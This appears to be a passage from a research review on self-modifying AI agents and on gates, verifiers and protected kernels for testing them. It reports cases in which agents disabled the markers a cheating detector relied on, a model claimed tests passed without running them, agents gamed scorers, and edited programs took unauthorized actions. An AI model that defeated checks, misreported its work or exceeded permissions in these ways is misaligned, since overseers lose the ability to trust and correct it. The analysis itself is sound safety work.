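Other researchers have built systems whose whole purpose is to change themselves. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, kept Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites itself but replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with one simple coding agent and repeats the following loop:

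1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. High scores and few offspring improve an agent's chances, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
2. It analyses the logs of the parent's benchmark attempts and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent receives the proposal as a coding task and writes the feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and on one of the two benchmarks the strongest agents go on to 200 in all.
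5. The new agent joins the archive if it compiles and can still edit code.

The language model behind the agents never changed. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source software, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. These gains came from mundane edits that let the agents view a file by line, replace one passage instead of overwriting the whole file, and make several attempts at a task and have a model pick the best.

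*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) describes a similar experiment in which an agent that edits its own code raised its score from 17% to 53% on a random subset of the same SWE-bench tasks. Both experiments used models that are now old, so the scores matter less than the size of the gain.

Part of the measured gain came from choosing the best agent by its score. On the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, that agent reached 38.0%, up from 14.0%, a gain of 24 points. On the full benchmark the gain was 16.5 points, almost a third smaller. The full benchmark includes those 50 tasks, so the gain on the others was probably smaller still. If a gate scores many candidates on the same tasks and certifies the best one, that candidate's score will overstate its ability in the same way.

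Most of the improvement was real, however. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which it had never seen, while the first agent scored 14.2%. It also worked with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the first agent's harness.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran two reduced versions of the system. In one, the original agent made all the changes without benefiting from them, and the early gains soon tapered off. In the other, the system kept no archive, and the latest working agent always modified itself. A bad edit then made later improvements harder. This result supports the argument that a self-modifying agent can damage the abilities it would need to repair itself.

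With an archive, temporary damage can be useful. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their parents, and a gate that rejected every decline in score would have ended that lineage. But joining the archive gave an agent no authority outside the sandbox. An operator could keep weak or odd versions in an archive for further development and still apply a strict gate to the version that does real work.

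### A perfect score from a disabled check

In a separate experiment, Zhang, Hu and colleagues gave the system a task more closely related to safety. In very long conversations, the underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text without running the tool. In one case it reported that six software tests had passed when it had run none. The goal was to evolve an agent that no longer did this.

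To detect the fakes, the agent's code added markers to the record of each real tool call. A model that imitated such a record would copy the markers, so a checking program searched the model's own text for them. An agent scored one point if its log had no detected fakes and another if it used real tools in every call to the model. The system ran for 150 rounds and tested each agent on three coding tasks.

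Agent 96 scored 1.67. Its lineage had improved the records of tool use and tried several genuine fixes, such as deleting a claimed tool result when no tool had run. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two edits. It had deleted the code that added the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The model could still fake tool calls, but the checking program could no longer detect them.

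The agent could not reach the checking program, but the program relied on a record produced by the agent's own code, so changing that code was enough to defeat the check. An immutable kernel therefore has to protect the measurements as well as the scoring. Here, the kernel itself would have had to record every tool call as it happened.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues had also hidden the checking program from the agents while they edited themselves, because the agents cheated more often when they could read it. This experiment suggests that a kernel needs to prevent an agent from reading its tests as well as from writing to them, although doing both was not enough to prevent cheating here.

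The system would choose agent 114 over agent 96 if it used only their scores. The difference between them is visible only in their code, which the archive keeps for every version. Ganesan's rule that a person must review unusually large gains is meant for cases like this one, but it would miss an agent that disabled a check in several small steps.

This happened in one run with a small test, which isn't enough to estimate how often it would happen. In the main coding experiments, Zhang, Hu and colleagues found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour, but they scored those agents on coding rather than safety. They suggest a future version might include an unmodifiable part that can evaluate and halt the rest, which is essentially an immutable kernel.

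### Hyperagents and the editable improvement procedure

The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change the procedure that decided what to improve next. Some of the same researchers worked on *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which removed that restriction. It combined the part of an agent that does tasks and the part that modifies agents into one program, and let the program edit all of itself.

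Their reason was that the older design works well only for coding. An agent that gets better at coding also gets better at editing its own code, but getting better at another task, such as writing poetry, would not necessarily help it do that. If the agent can edit its improvement procedure, it can improve that procedure directly, whatever the task.

Several parts still stayed out of the agents' reach:

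| Part of the system | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents, main experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and workflow for doing tasks | Editable | Editable |
| Procedure that decides what to change | Fixed | Editable |
| Model weights | Fixed | Fixed |
| Choice of which stored agent to modify | Fixed | Fixed |
| Benchmark and scoring | Fixed | Fixed |

Hyperagents made gains on Polyglot comparable to those of the Darwin Gödel Machine. The system also improved at reviewing research papers and designing rewards for robots, where the Darwin Gödel Machine did poorly unless someone customised it. The agents added a lasting memory and a record of their own performance to the improvement procedure. Agents developed on the paper and robot tasks were then good at producing graders for Olympiad-level mathematics. Nearly all of that benefit came from the part that modifies agents, not the part that does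 tasks, so the system had learned something general about how to improve.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested the system on finite benchmarks with a fixed mix of tasks, and they do not claim that the improvement speeds up or continues without limit.

The experimenters fixed at least one part of what looks like an immutable kernel, the choice of which agent to modify, to isolate the effects of the other changes. In their view, a fully self-referential system should in principle be able to modify every part of itself, including the evaluation. They also report preliminary results from letting the system improve this selection rule. A component fixed to simplify an experiment may become editable in the next version, so an operator who relies on it staying fixed should make the protection explicit.

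Other agents modify themselves while they are running. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Gödel Agent, which replaces parts of its own program as it runs, and Live-SWE-Agent, which evolves its tools while it works on a software problem. A gate that compares one finished version with the next would not detect either change until the work was over. Unless the kernel checks each edit before it takes effect, these agents do some of their work as untested versions.

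### How safety declines across layers

Hyperagents has also undergone a direct security test. In an experiment described by Pu and colleagues, Roesner and Kohno (2026) contaminated the benchmark but did not change the agent's code. Some of the benchmark's tasks involved websites with self-signed certificates, which no outside authority has vouched for. A program that checks certificates properly will refuse to connect to such a site. The part of the system that modifies agents responded by adding a standing instruction to skip the check.

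Later generations inherited the instruction. They wrote insecure code for harmless tasks unrelated to the contaminated ones, even after further rounds of evolution on a clean benchmark. Presumably the clean tasks rewarded working code, and code that skips a security check usually still works. An operator who removed the contaminated tasks would still have had an insecure agent. In Tallam's experiment with memories, much of the behavioural change also outlasted the text that had caused it.

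Making the benchmark immutable would not have prevented this, because it would have preserved the contaminated tasks along with the rest. A separate test for insecure code, applied to every new version regardless of its benchmark score, might have helped.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) introduced the term misevolution for harmful changes that arise as an agent improves itself. The study examined an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow. It tested whether an agent kept its safety training after updating its own weights, and whether automatic changes to the order and arrangement of its workflow steps made it less safe.

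The study found problems along all four routes and identified two features that ordinary safety tests can miss. Some risks emerge only over time, so testing the original agent will not find them. An agent can also create a vulnerability by itself, without an attacker.

Related work reviewed by Pu and colleagues supports the concern about several of these layers:

- **Weights.** Further training on harmless data can weaken a model's safety behaviour.
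- **Memory.** Accumulated experience can weaken safety too. Poisoned memories can redirect later actions, and stored conversations can expose private information.
- **Skills.** A growing collection can make it harder for an agent to retrieve the right skill, and its performance may fall.
- **Evaluation.** The score a system uses to accept changes can rise while an outside measure of correctness falls.

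Some of this evidence comes from systems that do not direct their own improvement. Pu and colleagues distinguish findings about recursive self-improvement from findings in related systems, such as a model that a person retrains once. Findings of the second kind show that such a change can reduce safety, but not that an agent would choose to make it.

The results also do not establish which layer is most dangerous. The failures were a lost refusal in one experiment, insecure code in another, and a disabled check in a third. These failures have no common unit, and each experiment used different agents and tasks. An operator could compare the layers by running the same safety tests on one agent after changes to each layer in turn.

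Researchers have repeated the capability results more thoroughly than the safety results. Several systems have now improved themselves by editing their own code, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues compared their own system with the Darwin Gödel Machine. The safety findings agree in direction, but they come mostly from different setups rather than repetitions of one experiment. This agreement makes it more likely that the problem is general, but it is little evidence of how large the effect is in any one setup.

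### Whether self-modification is riskier than other actions

Some of these experiments support specific reasons for ranking self-modification as the riskiest operation. Irregular's agent made one repair that carried over to every service using the same model, and Roesner and Kohno's agents passed on an insecure habit for generations. Agent 114 showed that a self-edit can disable the means of noticing a problem.

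Agents can also act dangerously without modifying themselves. Irregular had previously found that agents sometimes take offensive security actions during routine tasks without being told to. Many of the Darwin Gödel Machine's self-edits, by contrast, only made files easier to view and change. The experiments are consistent with self-modification being dangerous when it affects shared weights, inherited instructions or the measurements used to calculate a score, but they do not show that every self-edit is more dangerous than every other action.

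The experiments also don't show how often deployed agents change themselves. Researchers who study a failure look for conditions that produce it, and those conditions may be rare in deployment. Suppose an agent retrained its own model in half of all test runs, but only one company in 1,000 gave its agents the necessary access. If nothing else differed, the behaviour would occur at about one company in 2,000. Irregular expects more companies to run their own models and let agents maintain them, which would raise the figure even if the agents stayed the same.

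A direct test of the ranking would need a control group. The Darwin Gödel Machine experiments already included part of one, a version in which the original agent made all the changes. Zhang, Hu and colleagues compared this version with the self-modifying one on coding ability. Safety tests on both would show whether safety declines faster when agents modify themselves than when a fixed agent modifies them. A third group could do the same tasks without saving any changes, which would separate the harm done by self-modification from the harm done by ordinary work.

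Pu and colleagues propose a related method for evaluating systems that revise their own improvement procedure. Researchers would let a system continue from the same point with the old procedure and with the new one, on equal budgets, and compare the results. In the studies Pu and colleagues reviewed, researchers who evaluated revised procedures focused on capability gains and paid less attention to whether safety constraints survived or people could still intervene.

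## Experiments on testing an agent again after a change

If self-modification can make an agent less safe, the obvious remedy is to test it again after each change. Two studies from October 2026 looked at what this takes in practice. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, is about what a system does with its test results. Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, measured how far an operator can trust an automated verdict and how completely a bad change can be reversed.

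### A cached permission check

In Zhang and colleagues' main example, a program asks a service for permission before every protected action. A language model instructed to lower the program's running costs rewrites it to store the service's answer. The new program repeats the full check only when the permission token's version number changes.

The study assigns 12 units to a full check, 1 to looking up a version number, and 1 to the action itself. Ten actions under an unchanged token would use 130 units with the original program and about 32 with the new one. The new program also passes every test, because under the service's current rules the version number changes whenever the permission does.

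Then the service adds delegated permission. Suppose a manager grants access to an employee, who passes it on to the agent. If the manager later withdraws the employee's access, the agent loses its permission too, but its token keeps the same version number. Because the number hasn't changed, the new program keeps acting without permission, while the original program stops because it checks with the service every time.

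As with Shajari's trading agent, the certificate no longer applies even though nobody has changed the agent. A trigger that responds only to edits, such as a changed fingerprint in the agent's list of skills, would miss this.

Zhang and colleagues ran 72 such histories with three language models as editors. After four rounds of editing under a full set of tests, the researchers introduced either delegated permission or a classification of resources that could override a token. Of the 24 programs edited by GPT-5.6 Sol, 22 then took unauthorized actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs tended to leave permitted work undone instead. Qwen3 Coder's programs and all 72 original programs remained correct.

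GPT was not a careless editor, since it never produced an unsafe running version in a separate experiment where the rules stayed the same. Its programs for one task in that experiment cut costs by 76%, compared with 25% for Qwen's correct programs. A better optimizer may rely on more of the assumptions that its tests allow.

### Old scores and unused repairs

Zhang and colleagues also tested what happens when the stored scores in an archive of versions are out of date. They ran 48 histories, half with the Darwin Gödel Machine's own selection functions and half with OpenEvolve, an open-source system for evolving programs. They introduced the new permission rule after the eighth edit.

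When the system ranked programs by their stored scores, it kept the same unsafe programs through the hundredth edit in 22 of the 48 histories, although all 22 archives contained a correct program. In one archive, the third edit had produced a fast program with a cached permission, and the ninth and thirteenth edits had produced correct ones. The program from the third edit still had the best stored score. When the researchers ran the current tests on the whole archive, that program's score fell to zero, and the system switched to the one from the thirteenth edit before the editor had written any new code.

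To measure the effect, the researchers split each history after the twentieth edit. One branch continued with the old scores and the other with refreshed ones. After 60 edits, the results were:

| Scores used | Unsafe, original tests | Fully correct, original tests | Unsafe, independent tests | Fully correct, independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 22 of 48 | 7 | 25 of 48 | 6 |
| Refreshed | 0 of 48 | 48 | 3 of 48 | 43 |

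The programs that fell into neither category took no unauthorized actions but failed at permitted work. The original tests here include those for the new rule. The independent tests combined events in ways that were new to both the editor and the selection procedure.

The original tests missed a fault in one of the three remaining unsafe programs. The program stored a separate decision for each request but only one version number for all of them. After a permission changed, checking request A updated the shared number, which made the old decision about request B look current. The fault appears only when the two requests arrive in the wrong order. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, notes more generally that an unsafe change can lie dormant until a later task activates it. Refreshing the scores applies only the tests an operator already has, so it won't catch faults those tests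 don't cover.

The failure occurred with Sonnet as well as GPT. Sonnet produced the unsafe programs in an experiment with Casbin, a real program for enforcing access rules. Stored scores left 12 of 24 histories unsafe, while current tests corrected all 24.

### Checking the version that will run

In each round, an archive supplies one version to run and one to edit next. A system could apply the current tests to either, both or neither. Zhang and colleagues tried all four combinations in the 72 histories for six rounds after the rule change.

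Testing only the version to be edited next had no effect on what ran. The system ran an unsafe program in 132 of 432 rounds, as often as with no new tests, and 22 histories still ended unsafe. In 123 of those 132 rounds, the editor had just produced a program that would have passed.

Testing only the version to be deployed reduced the unsafe rounds from 132 to zero on the original tests. The system still edited an unsafe program in 46 rounds, but this did no harm because those drafts never ran. Testing this way required 23% more test runs, and the deployed programs still cost 36% less to operate than the originals.

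For an operator, this means the gate belongs at the point of activation. Screening an agent's proposals carefully is not enough if the company then restarts whichever stored version has the highest score.

### When every candidate fails

A gate can also detect that a program fails and still leave it running. In each round of the study by Zhang and colleagues, the candidates were the current program and two proposed edits. If all three failed, one common rule kept the current program. The researchers compared this rule with one that returned to the original program, starting from 42 programs that had already failed. They gave both rules the same proposals and test results.

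In 6 of the 42 cases, the current program and all of GPT's proposals failed. The same happened with Sonnet's proposals in 8 cases. Keeping the current program left all 14 unsafe, while returning to the original made all 14 safe. The originals were correct, so this follows almost by definition, but the situation is common enough to matter. In a longer experiment, there were 346 rounds in which full testing rejected every candidate and an unsafe program kept running. All but one of these rounds involved Qwen, and they came from only nine starting points, so they show how long such a failure can last rather than how often one begins.

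Stronger editors usually repaired the fault within a few rounds, but a fallback was still necessary. In that longer experiment, all 66 of Sonnet's histories ended with a correct program, so a test at the end would have found nothing wrong, but 39 of them had run an unsafe program along the way.

The fallback has to pass the current tests too. For each of the 72 histories, Zhang and colleagues found the latest program that had passed the complete old tests. Under the new permission rule, 20 of these programs were unsafe and another 15 failed in other ways. In another experiment, a new requirement for receipts made every stored program invalid, including the original, so the only safe response was to pause. The pauses would have been short, because 23 of 24 histories had a working repair after one round and the last had one after two.

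The starting point for repairs also matters. After six rounds of editing the failed program, 14 of the 42 were still unsafe, compared with one when the original was edited instead. Most of this difference came from Qwen, while GPT and Sonnet repaired nearly everything from either starting point. An operator with a weaker editor may do better to go back to the original than to patch a failed version.

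In the study's largest experiment, with 288 histories, self-improvement with full testing from the start still cut operating costs by 43% and produced correct programs every time. Lighter testing in the first three rounds, with no fallback, led to savings of 61%, but only 193 of the programs were correct. These savings exclude the cost of testing. If each version handled only one batch of work before being replaced, testing cost more than the improvements saved. At 100 batches per version, the total cost including tests was 63% of what the original program would have cost.

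All these tasks had a correct original program, a clear rule about what was permitted and a test that applied the rule correctly. Zhang and colleagues also tried self-improvement on simulated airline and retail conversations. In these, the share of unauthorized actions proposed after a customer withdrew consent did not rise (16 of 168 before self-improvement and 14 of 168 after it). Their results are therefore better evidence about how a failure persists than about how often self-improvement causes one.

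### How far to trust the verifier

Few operators have a test that is always right, and many use a language model as a judge, particularly for work that a program can't grade. Wang and Qi built a platform at the software company Uniphore that improves its own deployed agents, and they propose a rule for when it may do so unattended. The rule requires that the operator has kept the old version and that the verifier's measured strength is above a set minimum. If either condition is unmet or unmeasured, a person decides.

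Strength here means agreement with a trusted reference on the same recorded attempts. Wang and Qi use the Matthews correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for no relationship and −1 for perfect disagreement. If TP and TN are the numbers of correct approvals and correct rejections, and FP and FN the numbers of wrong approvals and wrong rejections, it equals

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

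A judge scored 80 attempts at airline customer-service tasks from the τ²-bench benchmark. The reference was a program that mainly checked whether the airline's database ended up in the right state. The program passed 38 attempts and failed 42. Compared with this reference, the judge wrongly approved 4 attempts and wrongly rejected 8, so its strength was (30 × 38 − 4 × 8) / √(34 × 38 × 42 × 46), or 0.70.

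Its accuracy was 85%, but accuracy can be misleading. If 95% of attempts are good, a verifier that approves everything is 95% accurate but has a strength of 0.

The figure of 0.70 is uncertain because the agent tried each of 20 tasks four times, and all four wrong approvals came from the same task. Allowing for this, the 95% interval runs from 0.36 to 1.00. Strength also combines two kinds of error. Another verifier, which compared the agent's actions with a reference list, had a similar strength of 0.67 but wrongly approved 21% of bad attempts, about twice the judge's rate. The theorems about gates take the false acceptance rate as given, but an operator has to measure it. Showing that it is at most 5% would require the verifier to reject about 59 different bad tasks without a mistake.

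The platform's own gate had a worse problem, as it failed to detect unbalanced training data. Before retraining a model, the platform used a judge to score the data from 0 to 1, and the score was supposed to fall if a few tasks supplied most of the examples. In the deployed setting, the score was 0.250 in all 40 runs, however unbalanced the data were, and it was still 0.250 when Wang and Qi removed every mention of balance from the prompt. In 9 of the 37 configurations of judge, wording and data they tried, the score was the same at every level of imbalance. The software reported no error, so the gate had seemed to work.

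All nine cases involved the smallest of three judge models. That model also ran 33 of the 37 configurations, so the count alone is weak evidence, but both larger models' scores did respond to imbalance on the same data. The small model also followed a clearer instruction that capped the score at 0.10 for any data in which one task supplied more than half the examples.

As an easy test for this fault, Wang and Qi recommend deleting the property the gate is supposed to judge and checking whether the score changes. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) adds the opposite requirement, that a verdict should stay the same when an edit leaves the judged property alone. High agreement with people does not show that a gate meets either requirement, because a simple model that used only the surface form of the answers reproduced 55–67% of the labels in five public data sets.

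The software around a judge can also fail. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an optimizer that replaced a judge's scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge then produced text with no ratings in it, and the software silently recorded a 3 out of 5 for everything. Since 3 was close to the human average, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points and the gate promoted the empty guide. A fail-closed gate, which treats missing ratings as a failure, would have rejected it. Wahi now lets simple mechanical checks overrule the judge, but never the reverse.

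A strength figure also means little without the name of the reference. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge with two groups of people who had rated the same 1,600 summaries. Its scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. The figure can also go out of date. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) found that replacing a judge can reorder the items it scores, and recommends trying each new judge on a fixed set of examples first. Wang and Qi treat any strength measured before a change of model or settings as unmeasured, which in effect means that the verifier needs recertification too.

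Wang and Qi also tried to show that weak verifiers choose worse changes, but the results were inconclusive. They created verifiers of known strength by reversing some of the reference's verdicts at random, and had each one choose among eight versions of the airline agent. As strength fell from 1 to about 0, the chosen version's success rate on new tasks fell by 6.7 percentage points. But the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.23), and a second set of tasks, from retail, showed no trend. The experiment was unlikely to detect a trend because the best choice was only 6.9 points better than the average version. They estimate that a clear answer would take about 220 test tasks instead of 20. Operators therefore can't use these data to set a minimum strength.

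### Stored copies and rewritten undos

Keeping the old version matters because otherwise a model has to write an undo, and the same verifier that approved the mistake must approve it. Wang and Qi compared the two methods on prompt edits. Both the agent and the simulated customers vary from run to run, so even the unchanged agent repeated its outcome on only 95% of the test tasks. After they restored the stored prompt, the figure was again 95%. They then hid the old prompt and had a model write three undos. The gate refused all three, which matched the original outcomes on 75%, 83% and 90% of tasks, compared with 98% for the unchanged agent on the same tasks.

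Restoring identical text was bound to work in this setting. Their definition of an agent covers weights, prompt, tools and skills but not memory, and in Tallam's experiment memory preserved most of the behavioural shift. A stored copy has to include everything the change could have affected.

Undoing a change to an agent can also erase later changes if it restores too much. In *EvoUndo*, Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026) had a model write both a change to an agent's harness and a procedure for undoing it. For 197 of the 478 changes that improved the agent, the undo procedure failed when they tested it from other starting states. In a separate set of 300 tasks, they made a second, legitimate change and then tried to reverse only the first. Restoring a snapshot of the whole harness always erased the second change too. Restoring a snapshot of only the affected parts succeeded all 300 times, and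 model-written undos succeeded 243 times. When both changes affected the same part, these two methods succeeded only 159 and 131 times, respectively.

Undoing a change does not reverse what the agent did while the change was in place. Wang and Qi deployed three changes that their gate had approved and compared the outcomes on 50 tasks with the original agent's. The changes altered the outcome of 17% of tasks beyond normal variation. Twenty outcomes went from success to failure and 18 from failure to success, so the average score hardly changed.

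This is a weakness in their rule, which doesn't limit how many outcomes a change may alter. An agent that issues refunds could satisfy both conditions and still send money to the wrong people before anyone rolled it back. An operator could limit the damage by giving each new version only a small share of the work at first. Rolling back can also add to the damage. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) warns that an agent restored to an earlier state may repeat a payment unless the system records what the agent has already done.

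### Noticing that a new test is due

In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, every system learned at once that the permission rules had changed. A deployed agent may get no such notice. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) studied whether agents can detect a change themselves. Agents wrote programs for five kinds of task, including video games and a daily report, and some instructions also called for checks on whatever the program relied on. The researchers then changed the environment so that many programs failed.

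The checks written by OpenAI's Codex missed between 52% and 89% of the failures in four of the five areas. In one game, a submarine rescues divers, and the program checked that reaching a diver added one to the number aboard. After a change made the divers swim away, the submarine never reached one. Rescues fell to zero, but no alarm was raised because the check only applied when the submarine reached a diver. Even so, when the researchers called Codex back without telling it what had changed, it fixed about 90% or more of the missed failures in the three areas where they measured this.

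Telling Codex that only a failed check would call it back reduced the share of failures its checks missed from 69% to 6% in the submarine game and from 95% to zero in the report task. Three open-weight models still missed 84% to 100% of failures in the report task. A one-line alarm outside the program, which went off when successes fell below half their usual number, missed less than 10% of failures in three areas.

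These results support putting the trigger in the kernel rather than in the agent's own checks. But an alarm based on task success would not have caught the cached permission, because an agent that acts without permission still completes its tasks. To catch that kind of failure, the service or a person has to notify the kernel of the rule change.

### What a recertification rule must specify

Suppose the company with the bug-fixing agent hosts its code on a site that introduces delegated access. Under the company's rule so far, a certificate lapses only when files change, and no file has changed. The company needs to extend the rule so that a certificate also lapses when the permissions or services it was based on change. It then has to write tests for delegated access and run them on every stored version it might use, because it can no longer rank those versions by their old scores.

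The gate should run those tests on every version before it starts, including one an engineer restores by hand. If the running version fails, the kernel should switch to a stored version that passes, or stop the agent if none does. Meanwhile, the agent can keep drafting repairs in its sandbox, starting from a failed version or the original.

If a language model judges any of the permission tests, the certificate should record the judge's strength, its false acceptance rate, the reference used to measure both, and the exact model and settings. If any of these changed, a person would take over the decision again until someone had remeasured the judge. The evidence doesn't yet support a particular minimum strength, so the company would have to set one based on how much damage a wrong approval would do.

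Neither October study tests an agent trying to deceive its examiner. Wang and Qi explicitly leave out adversarial and misaligned agents, and the editors in Zhang and colleagues' experiments had instructions to preserve every permission rule. A judge's strength of 0.70 on ordinary mistakes could be far lower on work designed to fool it. An agent that recognises when it is being tested could also pass current, well-designed tests and then behave differently once deployed.

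## What running systems with protected kernels have shown

Evidence about kernels in everyday use comes from builders' accounts of running their own self-modifying systems. Three such accounts appeared between August and October 2026. None included a control, such as the same agent running without its protected part, so nobody can tell how many failures the protection prevented. The accounts are more useful for the faults they report, which builders have little reason to invent.

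### The Infinity Machine's one gated edit

The Infinity Machine, Ganesan's research agent, works on problems whose answers a program can check, such as finding a shorter quantum circuit. In October 2026 it worked on fourteen problems for about $180 in model usage and beat the published results on four open problems in quantum information.

The kernel holds the scorers, the hidden data and everything else that determines the agent's grade. The agent may edit other parts, including a playbook of lessons from earlier runs and the procedure it uses to propose changes to itself. The kernel also keeps its own record of every tool call, so an agent can't earn a perfect score by deleting markers from its own log, as a Darwin Gödel Machine agent did.

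The gate judged only one edit that the system had derived from its own research. After 16 runs, the system condensed the agents' notes into four pieces of advice for the playbook. One was to list the search methods that earlier runs had tried and pick a new one. Another was to try a restricted search for about a minute before spending a large budget on it. The gate compared the agent with and without this advice:

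| Check | Limit | Playbook edit |
|---|---|---|
| Files | At most 12, none in the kernel | Within the limit |
| Score on the regular tasks | No drop beyond 0.03 | Rose from 0.927 to 0.944 |
| Score on the held-out tasks | No drop beyond 0.03 | Stayed at 1.000 |
| Size of the gain | A person reviews anything above 0.3 | 0.017 |
| Cost | At most 1.5 times the old cost | Rose from $2.72 to $5.50, or 2.02 times |

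The gate rejected the edit on cost, because the advice made the agent run more experiments.

The gate applied its rule correctly, but I doubt that its test could have detected good advice. The advice came mostly from searches for mathematical objects, while the gate tested it on five small programming and optimisation tasks, such as parsing a data file and packing bins. The held-out score was already at its maximum, so it could not rise. Ganesan also ran each task only once, so a gain of 0.017 is within the noise. Because the gate refused the advice, all the discoveries came from the unedited agent, and Ganesan concludes that there is no evidence yet that the system improves itself on these problems. We can also learn almost nothing about the gate's false acceptance rate from a single refusal.

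*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) covers many more decisions. After a failure, its agent proposes lasting changes to its own behaviour, and an outside program replays recorded cases to decide whether to keep them. Of 383 proposals rejected because of these replays, 211 fixed the failure that had prompted them but made the agent worse at something it was supposed to preserve. A program that checked only the original failure would have accepted all 211. The outside program examined at most two protected cases per round, so it probably missed other conflicts.

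The agent's performance also declined as accepted rules accumulated, although each rule had passed individually. Ganesan's gate could miss a similar slow decline because it compares each edit only with the version before it. Five edits that each raised the agent's cost by half could all pass, making it more than seven times as expensive. Comparing each edit with the original version as well would catch this.

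### Why a protected scorer can still be a bad scorer

Ganesan saw no attempt to read the hidden data or escape the sandbox, though nobody searched the logs systematically for one. The agents gamed the scorers four times anyway, by submitting work that the scorers overvalued:

- One task was to build the smallest neural network that can add two ten-digit numbers. Agents had already found a network with five parameters. In the next session they reached "one" within 2.5 minutes by writing the other four into the program as constants, which the scorer didn't count.
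- On a task about quantum error-correcting codes, the scorer gave partial credit for near misses. A failed attempt at a larger code scored 0.8127, while the best valid code scored 0.80.
- In a search for planets, agents looked for dips in the brightness of stars. The scorer accepted dips of 500% to 1,200%, although a star cannot lose more than 100% of its light.
- The next version of that scorer limited the credit for some common findings but not for single dips. One agent noted that "extra credit lies in uncapped single events" and submitted 240 of them.

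The kernel stayed intact in all four cases. But write protection also preserves any mistakes in the scorer, and an agent that searches hard for high scores is likely to find them. Of 104 recorded runs, 39 improved on their starting solution, but 8 of those 39 did so at least partly because of flaws in a scorer that Ganesan later fixed. In two of the four cases, the agents had described how they exploited the scorer in their own notes or final message before Ganesan noticed it in the scores, so reading what agents write is an additional check that takes little effort.

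Hidden data is a good defence against an agent that has merely adapted to the visible tasks. In *RRSI*, Lee (2026) reports that harness edits gained up to 14.1 points on the tasks used to select them but at most 4.7 on unfamiliar benchmarks, even with measures to limit such overfitting. But if the scoring rule is wrong, the hidden scores will be wrong too. When Ganesan re-scored one set of planet claims under stricter rules, the visible score fell from 94.5 to 30.5 and the hidden score from 77.5 to 21.75.

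In the system's autonomous mode, an agent chooses the problem and writes the scorer, and three checks replace the operator's approval. The worst fault in scoring passed all three. First, the kernel runs the scorer on cases with known answers. Second, an auditing agent tries to get invalid solutions past the scorer. Third, after the search, another agent checks the best solution without seeing the scorer.

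In one such run, the task was to find a sorting network for 31 inputs, meaning a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any 31 values in order. The best known network used 180 comparisons, and fewer would be better. The agent that wrote the scorer entered the two ends of the scoring range in the wrong order, so a network with n comparisons scored

(n − 175) / 11

The record therefore scored 0.455, a worse network with 186 comparisons scored 1, and a record-breaking network with 179 would have scored 0.364.

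The scorer gave the right answer on all eight known cases and rejected all 23 of the auditor's attempts to fool it. Those checks showed that it could recognise a valid network and count the comparisons, but not that a better network would score higher. No agent found a network with 179 comparisons, so the fault did no harm. If one had, the system would have treated it as worse and left it out of the final report. Ganesan, who made the same mistake by hand on a chip-design task, recommends checking that, among known cases, the better ones receive higher scores.

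The checks did prevent an error in another autonomous run. An agent had set up a task with a supposed record of 215, but the auditor found a public solution that scored 223. Without the audit, the system could have reported a rediscovery as a new record.

Correcting a scorer means changing the kernel, and Ganesan did this repeatedly within about a week, rewriting the planet scorer four times and fixing the chip-design scorer four times. The hand-written search strategies also had a large effect. Under the old strategies, some agents were told to cautiously improve a solution that was already a record, and they returned it unchanged. The first session with the new mathematical strategies produced one of the four quantum results. These changes did not pass through the gate, which checks only the agent's edits.

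Correcting a scorer also makes stored scores out of date, which was how unsafe programs stayed in use in the experiments by Zhang, Wang and colleagues. Ganesan's kernel now stores the scorer's raw measurements and recalculates the score whenever it needs one. A corrected scoring range therefore applies immediately to every stored solution, without rerunning a test that can take 12 minutes.

### Ouroboros and Hope

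In *Ouroboros*, Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues describe a coding agent that can rewrite its prompts, tools and core code. They report that one copy, Hope, ran for 161 days up to 6 August 2026. Hope communicated with about 3,600 people through channels such as web chat, voice and email, and used $110,600 worth of model calls. Its records list 1,085 self-modification commits, or saved changes to its own repository. People could suggest changes, but Hope decided which to pursue. When users noticed that it sometimes sent the same message twice, it found the cause and added a check for duplicates.

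The owner of an Ouroboros agent chooses one of three permission modes. In light mode, the agent cannot edit its own repository. In advanced mode, it can edit ordinary files but not the ones that govern it. In pro mode, it can edit the governing files too, subject to review.

A proposed change goes through the following steps:

1. A program runs basic checks and takes a fingerprint of the change.
2. A panel of language models reviews the change against the agent's constitution, a document of principles that the agent always has in its context. If too few reviewers respond, the change cannot count as approved.
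3. If the owner has chosen the fuller review setting, another reviewer considers how the change affects the whole repository.
4. The program takes the fingerprint again and stops the commit if anything has changed during the review.

The first five principles of the constitution form a protected core that the agent cannot delete or demote. They include the operator's authority to shut down or replace the agent, the requirement that models review the agent's self-modifications, and the agent's freedom to rewrite its code and prompts.

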